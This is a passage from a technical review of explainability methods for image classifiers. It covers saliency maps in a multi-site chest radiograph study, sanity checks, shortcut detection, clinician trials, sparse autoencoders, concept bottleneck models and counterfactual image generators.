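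LIME needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels, blanks out random sets of patches and records the model's output each time. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

output ≈ a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is blank, and aᵢ becomes the patch's value on the map. If the output averages 0.8 when the heart is visible and 0.3 when it is blank, the heart gets a value of about 0.5.

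SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. Suppose a model's output is 0.1 with no features present, 0.3 with only feature A, 0.2 with only feature B, and 0.8 with both. Feature A adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.4. Feature B adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its share is 0.3. The shares sum to 0.7, the difference between the output with both features and the output with neither.

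An image has too many pixels for software to try every order, so the software estimates each pixel's share. One method picks a random background image and a random point partway between it and the patient's image. It measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel at that point, multiplies this by the pixel's difference between the two images, and averages the results over many picks.

### Why a class activation map repeats the score

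Many convolutional networks end with two simple steps. Global average pooling replaces each channel with its average over the grid, and a linear layer then computes a weighted sum of these averages and adds a constant, the bias. If the grid has N cells and Aₖ(u) is the value of channel k in cell u, the score for a finding is

z = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/N) Σᵤ Aₖ(u)

where wₖ is the weight of channel k and b is the bias. The class activation map applies the same weights in each cell without averaging first:

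M(u) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u)

Adding up the map over all cells gives Σₖ wₖ Σᵤ Aₖ(u), which is N times the weighted sum in the score. Therefore

Σᵤ M(u) = N(z − b)

In such a network, Grad-CAM produces the class activation map divided by N, with negative values set to zero. It gives channel k a weight of wₖ/N, because raising the channel by a small amount in any one cell changes the score by wₖ/N times that amount.

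Suppose a grid has four cells with map values of 6, 2, 1 and −1. Their mean is 2, so z − b is 2. Another radiograph with a value of 2 in every cell has exactly the same score. The total of the map therefore gives no information beyond the score, and a doctor who sees a high score and a bright map has seen the same evidence twice. Only the arrangement of the values could contain new information about whether the answer is right. SHAP is similar because its shares always add up to a difference between outputs.

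### Two classifiers at three sites

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether the arrangement helps. They trained two classifiers, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, on radiographs from NIH. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network that ends in average pooling. ViT-B/16 has no such pooling step. It is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate.

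They tested both models on 21,834 other NIH radiographs, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, while the Stanford and Hanoi labels were a consensus of three or five radiologists. The team matched 12 findings across the sites, but Stanford had labels for only eight of them. Each model made 303,768 decisions, counting each labeled finding on each radiograph as one decision.

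The classifiers still ranked patients well at the new sites. The table gives the average AUROC at each site over the findings that could be compared there.

| | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| NIH → Stanford, eight findings | 0.857 → 0.824 | 0.844 → 0.803 |
| NIH → Vietnam, ten findings | 0.829 → 0.893 | 0.817 → 0.886 |

The rise in Vietnam probably owes something to the cleaner labels there, for the reason worked through in the previous section.

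The thresholds, which the team had chosen using NIH images, transferred much less well. DenseNet-121's sensitivity for pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 0.424 at NIH to 0.008 at Stanford, where it found one of 121 cases. ViT-B/16 found none. Yet their AUROCs for oedema at Stanford were 0.83 and 0.76, so a lower threshold would have caught many of these cases. DenseNet-121's sensitivity for an enlarged heart also fell, from 0.409 to 0.136. Some other sensitivities rose, such as ViT-B/16's for fibrosis (scarring of the lungs), which went from 0.202 at NIH to 0.447 in Vietnam.

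Each classifier therefore made a different mix of errors at each site, and a warning about individual errors would have been valuable. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the classifiers called positive were false alarms.

### Where the maps pointed

For 520 findings at Stanford, one group of radiologists outlined the abnormality and others separately marked the single point that best represented it. The radiologists' point was inside the outline 88.8% of the time. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was inside it for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with ViT-B/16.

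The results varied greatly between findings. DenseNet-121's maps hit the heart in 96.4% of the NIH radiographs on which a radiologist had marked it as enlarged, but hit thickening of the lung's lining in only 5.3% of the marked cases in Vietnam. The heart is large and in roughly the same place in everyone, so a map can hit it without being precise.

When a map misses the abnormality, the classifier may still be right, but for a poor reason. Pointing accuracy also can't serve as a warning in practice, because measuring it requires a radiologist to find the abnormality first. Chapagai and colleagues therefore needed a measure that software could calculate for every radiograph without a diagnosis.

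### Anatomical enrichment

They used software to outline the region containing the lungs and heart, and then calculated

E = (share of the map's total inside the region) / (share of the image the region covers)

If the region covers half the image and contains 80% of the map's total saliency, the enrichment E is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image scores 1. Dividing by the region's size matters because hospitals frame the chest differently, and a tightly framed chest fills more of the image, so it would contain more of any map. A classifier that relies on a marker in the corner should have low enrichment.

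Before the analysis, the researchers set out three hypotheses:

- For the same finding, maps are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
- Among flagged findings, maps are more concentrated on the chest when the flag is correct.
- Adding enrichment to the model's own confidence makes it easier to detect errors at a new hospital.

They measured confidence as the margin between the model's score and its threshold. For a probability p and threshold t, the margin is logit(p) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). With a threshold of 0.5, a probability of 0.6 gives a margin of 0.41 and a probability of 0.8 gives 1.39. They also checked how much the model's answer changed when they gave it a mirror image of the radiograph.

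The table shows how well confidence and Grad-CAM enrichment each separate correct flags from wrong ones, measured by AUROC. The last column shows how much the AUROC changes when enrichment is added to a combination of confidence and the mirror-image check, using weights fitted on half of the NIH test patients.

| | Confidence | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
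| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, Vietnam | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| ViT-B/16, Vietnam | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Enrichment was nearly useless for predicting errors in five of the six cases and always worse than confidence. Adding it to confidence never helped noticeably, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 at any site. DenseNet-121's maps were nearly always concentrated on the chest, with a median enrichment of about 1.6 for both correct and wrong flags. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm comes from what looks like strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence lies in the chest, as real evidence does.

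Grad-CAM was a poor fit for the transformer, producing maps spread almost evenly over the image. But LIME and SHAP also detected this model's errors at close to chance level, with AUROCs between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site.

Confidence helps only modestly in identifying wrong flags. In Vietnam, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's 1,160 flags were wrong. Keeping the more confident half lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. By these figures, discarding the less confident half would lose about 168 of the 504 correct flags, so it would be safer to use confidence to decide which flags a radiologist checks first.

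### How the relation reversed in Vietnam

At NIH, DenseNet-121's flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after accounting for confidence and the mirror-image check, so the fitted combination gave enrichment a small negative weight. In Vietnam, flags with more concentrated maps were more often correct, so the negative weight wrongly lowered their scores.

In an invented example, an error detector ranks flags by a score equal to their confidence minus half their enrichment, both measured relative to their averages. A higher score should mean a more trustworthy flag.

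| | Confidence | Enrichment | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital, correct flag | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Training hospital, wrong flag | 1.2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| New hospital, correct flag | 1.2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| New hospital, wrong flag | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

At the training hospital, confidence alone ranks the wrong flag higher, and subtracting half the enrichment corrects the order. The same subtraction reverses the order at the new hospital, where confidence alone ranks the flags correctly. The actual weight on enrichment was much smaller (−0.071), which limited the damage. In Vietnam, including enrichment lowered the combination's AUROC from 0.669 to 0.646, while confidence alone scored 0.685.

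When the researchers refitted the combination using local labels from the Vietnamese data, enrichment received a positive weight (+0.348), but the AUROC for wrong flags rose by only 0.009, which could be chance. LIME and SHAP were also more informative in Vietnam than at NIH, so the change was not specific to Grad-CAM.

Case mix probably explains much of the reversal. Within a single finding, enrichment was barely better than guessing at separating correct flags from wrong ones, with a median AUROC of 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Vietnam. Some findings have more concentrated maps than others. In Vietnam, the median enrichment was 1.94 for an enlarged heart and 1.33 for infiltration, a loose term for hazy patches in the lungs. DenseNet-121 flagged infiltration on at least 195 of the Vietnamese radiographs, but radiologists found it on only 58, so at least 137 of these flags were wrong. If most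 of the enlarged-heart flags were right, concentrated maps would seem to indicate correct flags overall, even if they didn't help identify which heart flags were correct. At NIH, infiltration was present on 18% of radiographs, compared with 2% in Vietnam, so its flags could be right far more often.

Label errors may also contribute. Some of the "wrong" flags at NIH are probably real findings that the reports or the extraction software missed, and their maps would look like those of correct flags. This weakens the NIH results more than those from the other two sites.

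The maps held more information about missed findings. DenseNet-121's maps for these were more concentrated than its maps for findings it had correctly ruled out, because the image often contains real evidence of a narrowly missed finding, but not quite enough to reach the threshold. The model's confidence already captures most of this information. At Stanford, enrichment with weights refitted on local labels raised the AUROC for detecting missed findings by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for ViT-B/16. A hospital with enough labelled radiographs to refit the weights would probably gain more by correcting its thresholds, as Chapagai and colleagues recommend.

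The study tested only one summary of a map, its concentration on the chest. This measure is coarse because a map centred on the wrong lung can score as highly as one centred on the tumour. Other summaries, such as how much different methods disagree, might work better. The study also didn't test how radiologists read the maps. A radiologist who compares a map with the shadows on the radiograph has more information than a single number provides.

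### Randomisation checks

Earlier research tested the more basic question of whether a map depends at all on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks had to memorise answers unrelated to the pictures. A useful map should change greatly in both tests.

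Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps, which show how sensitive the score is to each pixel, passed. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative values while tracing the score back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when everything the network had learned was erased, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. Maps from some other methods still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomised several layers, so a person judging by eye could easily have accepted them, even though the signs of the values had changed.

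The outcome of these checks depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both passed with these pictures. A picture with one object on a blank background is a weak test, because almost any map will highlight the object. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that a version of SHAP also responds to randomised weights.

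Chapagai and colleagues ran the weight test on their own classifiers. After they randomised the final layer, the correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps was 0.03 for DenseNet-121 and −0.13 for ViT-B/16, so both passed. Passing shows that a map reflects the model, which may still be wrong.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A map might still expose a classifier that relies on a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by training models to use shortcuts. In one experiment, models estimated a child's stage of development from hand radiographs, and every image from before puberty carried a hospital tag. Other models relied on a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model used its shortcut, the team added the shortcut to new images and required the model's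 answer to switch at least 85% of the time.

The four types of map tested, which did not include Grad-CAM, LIME or SHAP, highlighted the tag when it was present, even for models that did not use it. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between plain gradient maps and an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.65 for models that used the tag and 0.56 for models that did not. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. If nobody thought to examine images with the tag, the maps gave no visible sign of the problem.

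The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Those who saw only the predictions of a model with a shortcut gave it a median rating of 4. Those who also saw saliency maps gave it a 3, the middle of the scale, whether or not the researchers had warned them about shortcuts. Only people who had received the warning and used a tool that tests for a named concept, such as a stripe, gave it a median of 2.

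Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argued that similarity scores like these are hard to interpret and can't be compared between types of explanation. They replaced the human viewer with a second classifier, which predicted from an explanation whether the model used a shortcut. They used simple pictures of shapes to train 100 models with each shortcut and 100 without, and kept 30 of each for the test.

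The second classifier guessed correctly from heatmaps 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole picture. It could often do so even when the picture did not contain the shortcut. For example, if a stripe went with one shape in training, heatmaps of that shape without the stripe revealed the shortcut 90% of the time. Heatmaps can therefore contain information about a shortcut that people do not notice. However, the second classifier had learned from dozens of models known to use the same shortcut, and a hospital checking for an unknown fault would not have such models.

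### Clinicians who see heatmaps

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested heatmaps on clinicians, their intended users. In a randomised trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed descriptions and chest radiographs of patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Some of the AI answers came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased ones. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

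| | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no heatmap | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The biased model's heatmaps highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density, yet participants' accuracy remained far below the baseline. The estimated benefit of these heatmaps was 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The true benefit could therefore be moderate, but even 7.2 points would not have returned accuracy to the baseline. The participants also worked from written cases in an online survey, without the consequences of treating a real patient.

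*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a smaller experiment on brain scans, in which the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions. When they also saw saliency maps, it rose to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

If confidence is a better error signal than a saliency map, a hospital could use it to hide the answers most likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested how 259 clinicians would respond to this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The table covers the decisions where the researchers had marked the model's prediction as potentially harmful.

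| | Treatment decisions correct | Needed treatment not given | Unneeded treatment given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. When a prediction was withheld, clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you" on that condition, and they may have taken it as a hint that the patient did not have it. They could still see the model's predictions for the other conditions, which may have drawn their attention away. Missed treatment rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and two points among those who had, but the groups also differed in age and profession.

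The experiment was easier than real use, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. About 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. A working system would have to rely on something like the model's confidence, which in the three-site study was higher for a correct flag than for a wrong one only 61% to 69% of the time. It would withhold many correct predictions and show many wrong ones.

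### Finding faults across many images

The case for saliency maps is stronger when developers examine many of them before a classifier reaches patients. A bright corner in a single map could be a fluke, but one that recurs across a hundred maps suggests a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues describe how other researchers used LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. DeGrave and colleagues first suspected from saliency maps that COVID-19 detectors relied on markers and image borders, then confirmed it by editing the radiographs.

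Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects that a model relies on a particular feature to make saliency maps of images containing that feature, for the answer it is thought to favour. A developer can then remove the feature and check whether the answer changes. This second step is essential because maps often highlight a tag that the model ignores.

Clean-looking saliency maps are weak evidence that a classifier has no shortcuts. *A spatial correlation-guided deep fusion framework for multimodal lung cancer classification* presents Grad-CAM maps for 15 test cases, notes that they highlight the lungs and avoid artefacts, and concludes that the model's 98% accuracy comes from medically relevant features. But if a shortcut showed up in 5% of maps, a random sample of 15 would miss it 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵), while a sample of 100 would miss it less than 1% of the time. Even a larger sample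 could not rule out a shortcut inside the lungs, such as a difference in brightness or sharpness between scanners. Factory inspection is simpler because the highest value on an anomaly map determines whether a part is rejected.

Maps may also help a hospital notice that its images or patients have changed, since calculating enrichment requires no diagnoses. Chapagai and colleagues found that DenseNet-121's maps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Vietnam, and did not become more concentrated for any. For a collapsed lung, the median enrichment fell from 1.51 at NIH to 1.32 at Stanford and 1.26 in Vietnam. A hospital would have to track each finding separately, because the median over all findings stayed at about 1.6 at every site. With ViT-B/16, enrichment rose for some findings and fell for others.

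A change in the saliency maps is a reason to have radiologists label a sample of recent images, which would also supply the cases needed to reset the thresholds. It does not mean that the classifier has become less accurate, since in Vietnam the maps shifted while the average AUROC rose. Chapagai and colleagues did not test whether the maps would reveal changes that a simple count of flagged radiographs misses.

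## Concept dictionaries and counterfactual images outside the data they were built on

A saliency map highlights part of an image but doesn't identify what the model detected there. Other tools try to identify it. Sparse autoencoders break a network's internal activity into features such as "stripes". Concept bottleneck models first predict named concepts, then use them to make the final prediction. Counterfactual generators redraw the image so that the classifier's prediction changes. All three depend on components fitted to a particular set of images, often a curated one, so on a new kind of image an explanation can be wrong even when the classifier's prediction is right.

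### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a network processes an image, each layer produces a list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder rewrites x as a longer list, z, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from z. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the basic version:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

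loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and training adjusts the weights W and the biases b. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries in z, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features for each image. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature contributes to the reconstruction, and together the columns form the dictionary. After training, a person or a language model names each feature by looking at the images that activate it most and describing what they share.

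Suppose a layer produces only three numbers, and the dictionary has two features, "feathers" (1, 0, 0) and "water" (0, 1, 0). The strength of each feature is the matching number in x. The last column below is ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖².

| Image | Activity x | Active features | Reconstruction x̂ | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a pond (familiar) | (4, 3, 0.5) | feathers 4, water 3 | (4, 3, 0) | 1% |
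| Satellite dish | (1, 0, 5) | feathers 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 96% |
| Fish scales | (4, 0, 1) | feathers 4 | (4, 0, 0) | 6% |

The classifier uses x itself, so it could still recognise the dish from the third number. The dictionary has no feature for that number, and its output shows only a trace of feathers. The large reconstruction error reveals this failure, but reconstruction error doesn't reveal the failure on the fish scales, because the dictionary reconstructs them well using a feature with the wrong label.

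### Reconstruction error on other collections

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the share missed relative to the average activity μ, as ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − μ‖². They trained one dictionary on CLIP's activity for three collections of unlabelled images combined. The share missed was about 0.21 for CIFAR-100 (tiny pictures in 100 categories), 0.44 for a reduced version of ImageNet and 1.93 for CUB, a collection of bird photographs. A value above 1 means the reconstruction is worse than using the average. Bird photographs made up only about 6,000 of the roughly 156,000 training images, which may be why the dictionary represented them so badly.

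The researchers then used dictionaries to adjust CLIP, strengthening the features active in each image before classifying it. The table compares each collection's dictionary, trained on its own images, with the shared dictionary, which was trained on none of these four collections. The last two columns add a check that skips the adjustment if the share missed is higher than for 90% of the CIFAR-100 and reduced ImageNet training images.

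| Images | CLIP alone | Own dictionary | Shared dictionary | Shared, with check | Images adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 24.9% | 27.7% | 18.6% | 24.9% | 0% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 51.8% | 54.8% | 45.8% | 51.8% | 0.1% |
| Food | 80.7% | 81.2% | 81.1% | 80.7% | 0% |
| Satellite (EuroSAT) | 31.6% | 34.7% | 30.8% | 30.4% | 54% |

The check prevented the losses on aircraft and scenes but also removed a small gain on food. On the satellite images, it let through more than half of the adjustments, and accuracy was slightly lower than with no check. As with the fish scales, a low reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee that the features are useful.

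A dictionary can leave out information needed for classification even when it is trained on the same image collection used for testing. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced CLIP's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary trained on the reduced ImageNet, accuracy on that collection fell from 56.6% to 36.3%.

### What the features retain, and whether their names fit

Olson and colleagues trained one set of simple classifiers on dictionary features and another on the networks' original activity. Both the dictionaries and the classifiers were trained on ImageNet photographs. The table gives accuracy for the original activity first, then for the dictionary features. The "hard photographs" come from ImageNet-A, a set of natural images selected to be difficult for models.

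| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketches | Hard photographs | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2% → 83.8% | 75.0% → 75.5% | 62.2% → 63.4% | 58.2% → 61.8% | 75.2% → 66.3% |
| CLIP | 79.7% → 81.9% | 70.2% → 72.5% | 53.5% → 53.8% | 42.1% → 39.6% | 57.5% → 55.8% |
| ResNet | 80.1% → 78.3% | 68.6% → 66.4% | 28.8% → 25.4% | 5.0% → 2.6% | 27.3% → 23.2% |

Dictionary features improved performance on shifted images in only five of these 12 tests, although Olson and colleagues conclude that they improve it. For DINOv2, the loss of nearly nine points on artworks outweighs the three gains combined. The researchers suggest that ResNet did worse throughout because it was trained only on ImageNet and its features were too specific to that dataset.

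These accuracies measure whether the features retain useful information, not whether their names are right. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues tested the names in September 2026 in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They divided each image into 16 squares and had a model caption each square. They then gave a language model the captions from five images that strongly activated a feature, along with the feature's strength in each square, and had it guess what the feature represented. The language model then predicted the feature's strength in ten other images using only that guess and the captions. The interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

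Across 27 combinations of dictionary type, network and image collection, the dictionaries reconstructed 89% to 99% of the variation in activity, but their average interpretability scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Other common measures of interpretability did not agree with this score or with each other. Some of the low scores may be due to the captions, since a short description of a square leaves out much of what is in it. In a small survey, the language model's scores for individual images correlated with people's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The collections all show single, prominent objects, and the study did not test any shift, so there are doubts about the names even when the type of image stays the same.

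### Realigning a dictionary

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a method for adapting a concept dictionary to new data. A network's activity lies mostly along a limited number of directions, and these can rotate when the inputs change, so that the dictionary no longer matches them. The method estimates the new directions from about 2,000 unlabelled examples, rotates the dictionary towards them, and then refits it to reduce the reconstruction error. The encoder stays fixed, so each input activates the same features as before.

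The main experiments tested the language models GPT-2, Pythia and Llama on text rather than images. The shifted data were recent web pages, financial filings and prompts designed to induce false statements. One measure of faithfulness was how far the model's score for its answer fell when the researchers removed the 32 features that supposedly mattered most. On the misleading prompts, the repair raised this measure from 0.74 to 0.96 for one GPT-2 dictionary, but only from 0.789 to 0.794 for Llama. Rotation without refitting aligned the GPT-2 dictionary perfectly but lowered the measure to 0.44, so alignment alone is not enough to make a dictionary faithful.

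The method may not work as well for vision models. It also can't correct a wrong name. In the satellite dish example, refitting could change the direction of "feathers" from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 5). The reconstruction would then be perfect, but the explanation would still be "feathers". Lim and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the same features active does not ensure they keep their meaning.

Anyone using a dictionary on deployment images should therefore measure its reconstruction error on them and check whether the classifier makes the same predictions on the reconstructions as on the original images. People also need to look at the new images that activate each important feature and decide whether the feature's name still fits.

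### Using features to detect unfamiliar images

A dictionary may be able to warn of unfamiliar images even if its names are unreliable. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, published such a method, SAID, in July. It compares an image's features z with the average features μ of training images from the class that the classifier chose:

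s = (z · μ) / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖)

SAID averages this similarity over several layers and flags the image if the average is below a threshold. If the average duck has a value of 4 for feathers and 3 for water, a new duck with values of 5 and 4 scores almost 1. The fish scales, with 4 for feathers and 0 for water, would score 0.8 if the classifier called them a duck. The satellite dish would also score 0.8 if it were called a duck, because the formula ignores the overall strength of the features.

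With ImageNet as the familiar data and a vision transformer as the classifier, SAID had an average AUROC of 0.924 on eight collections of unfamiliar subjects, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. With a ResNet, it led by only 0.003. SAID scored 0.986 on handwritten digits and 0.981 on images from a COVID-19 collection, but only 0.726 on SSB-Hard, whose categories resemble ImageNet's. On SSB-Hard, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 84% of the unfamiliar ones. A radiograph from a new scanner differs from familiar radiographs far less than a handwritten digit differs from a photograph, so the high scores are weak evidence of how well SAID would detect such a radiograph.

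Karmacharya and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 name the features and judge whether the names fitted 200 familiar images and 400 shifted ones. The names fitted the shifted images less well, especially in later layers. This agrees with the fish-scale example, although GPT-5.5 was judging its own names and had been told to reject only clear mismatches.

A classifier can still be right about an unfamiliar image. Before using a warning that an image is unfamiliar, a hospital would need labelled local images to check whether the classifier is wrong more often on flagged images than on the rest, and whether the flag helps predict errors beyond what the classifier's own confidence already predicts.

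### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model works in two steps:

concepts = g(image)

answer = f(concepts)

For a photograph of a bird, g might output a yellow crown and black wings, and f would predict the species from this list. A person can correct a mistake in the list, and f then makes a new prediction.

In the bird photographs of CUB, each species nearly always has the same attributes, so the network g can recognise the species and then list its usual attributes without looking for them. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, tested for this with generated pictures of birds with one attribute changed. Given a blue jay with a yellow crown, one model still reported a blue crown, and its full list of attributes exactly matched the one for blue jays in training. The concept models tested could not reliably detect the changed attributes, although the researchers had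 kept only attributes that people could confirm in at least 90% of the pictures they checked. The generated pictures may also have differed from real photographs in other ways, so the changed attribute may not explain every error.

*Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that concept models' accuracy on birds fell from 80% to about 66% when the backgrounds changed. An ordinary classifier may lose as much, so the concepts are not necessarily the cause.

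A model's final answers can also remain accurate when its concept predictions are wrong. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied models that add a concept step to an existing network. Because concept labels are scarce, developers often teach this step with a separate set of images. In a test with synthetic pictures of coloured, textured shapes, the researchers taught the concepts from visually different images, such as abstract patterns. Concept accuracy was 98% on that kind of image and 77% on the shapes, yet the final answers were 100% correct. When the researchers replaced the model's mapping from concepts to answers with the true rule, the accuracy of the final answers fell to 21%.

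The learned f had compensated for the bad concepts. If a + b = 5 and a − b = 1, then a is 3 and b is 2, even if someone has labelled a + b "red" and a − b "striped". Similarly, with enough combinations of the network's activity, f can recover what it needs, whatever the combinations are called. On CIFAR-100, random combinations did almost as well as the same number of real concepts.

Developers can avoid needing a separate set of concept images by having another AI model label concepts in the images they plan to use, but its errors may follow a pattern. For example, if it labels a boat in every image that shows water, a model trained on those labels learns to do the same. When Schmalwasser and colleagues flipped 25% of the correct labels at random, the errors largely cancelled out and concept accuracy was 98%. With labels from CLIP, accuracy was 56%.

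The researchers also propose training a classifier to tell the concept-training images from the deployment images, a check that needs no concept labels. In their synthetic tests, the classifier's success at separating the two sets had a correlation above 0.9 with the concept errors. This separability is the distance d from the learning-theory bound, so it too may be near its maximum for most real collections, and it can't detect a change in what a concept means.

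### Correcting concepts by hand

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that when an image is noisy but still readable to an expert, correcting a newer model's concepts often fails to correct its answer. Named concepts rarely contain everything needed for the answer, so these models also pass other information from the image directly to the final step. With only a quarter of CUB's concepts available, CEM, a model with this bypass, was 74.4% accurate, compared with 56.5% for a strict bottleneck. But the bypassed information remains after an expert corrects every concept, and it misled the final step when the researchers added noise to the images. Once every concept was correct, the strict model was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because its final step received the same input.

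Their model, MixCEM, reduces the bypass when a concept prediction is uncertain. It multiplies the extra information by 1 − H(p), where H is the uncertainty of a predicted probability p. If p is 0.5, nothing gets through, and if p is 0.99, about 92% does. With 5% of pixels corrupted and no corrections, MixCEM was 29.7% accurate and CEM 24.1%, compared with more than 74% for both on clean images. Corrections helped MixCEM much more than CEM. However, the bypass would still stay open if the model gave a high probability to a blue crown on a yellow-crowned bird.

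*Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) says that, for unfamiliar medical images, correcting a model's concepts often requires specialist knowledge and does not consistently improve its answers. A hospital should therefore have specialists label the concepts in a sample of its own images and test whether correcting the model's concepts helps. It should also measure sensitivity and specificity for each concept, because most concepts are absent from any one image and a model can score well by reporting none. One model in Schmalwasser and colleagues' test had a concept accuracy of 85%, but 4% of its answers were correct under the true rule, barely above the 3% expected from guessing.

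### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image answers the question of what would have to look different for the classifier to change its mind. StylEx, which Google researchers introduced in 2021, builds on StyleGAN, a generator that turns a list of numbers, called style coordinates, into a picture. A second network learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it. StylEx adds an encoder, which converts a real image into a form the generator can use, and also gives the generator the classifier's output for that image. Training then minimises three things together:

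loss = lack of realism + difference from the original image + difference in the classifier's output

The last term discourages the generator from leaving out details the classifier uses. After training, software adjusts one style coordinate at a time, generates a new picture and records how the classifier's score changes. Suppose a retinal photograph scores 0.20 for disease. If adjusting one coordinate raises the score to 0.70 and adjusting another raises it only to 0.22, the software shows the first edit to a specialist, who decides what changed in the picture.

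The original demonstrations included faces, cats and dogs, leaves, birds and retinal photographs. Google researchers later applied the approach to chest radiographs and photographs of the outside of the eye. Most of these images show one subject in a fairly standard position. In an aligned face, the eyelids are always in about the same place, so one coordinate can control them in every picture. Images of a single part on an inspection bench have the same advantage.

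Street scenes are much harder for a generator to learn than images of a single object. One object that can take ten poses has ten possible arrangements, but five such objects have 100,000. A coordinate that brightens headlights may brighten them on every car, so a viewer can't tell which car affected the classifier's score. The encoder may also omit a small object or replace it with something more common. If the score is 0.9 for the photograph, 0.6 for its reconstruction and 0.3 after the edit, the reconstruction caused half of the fall.

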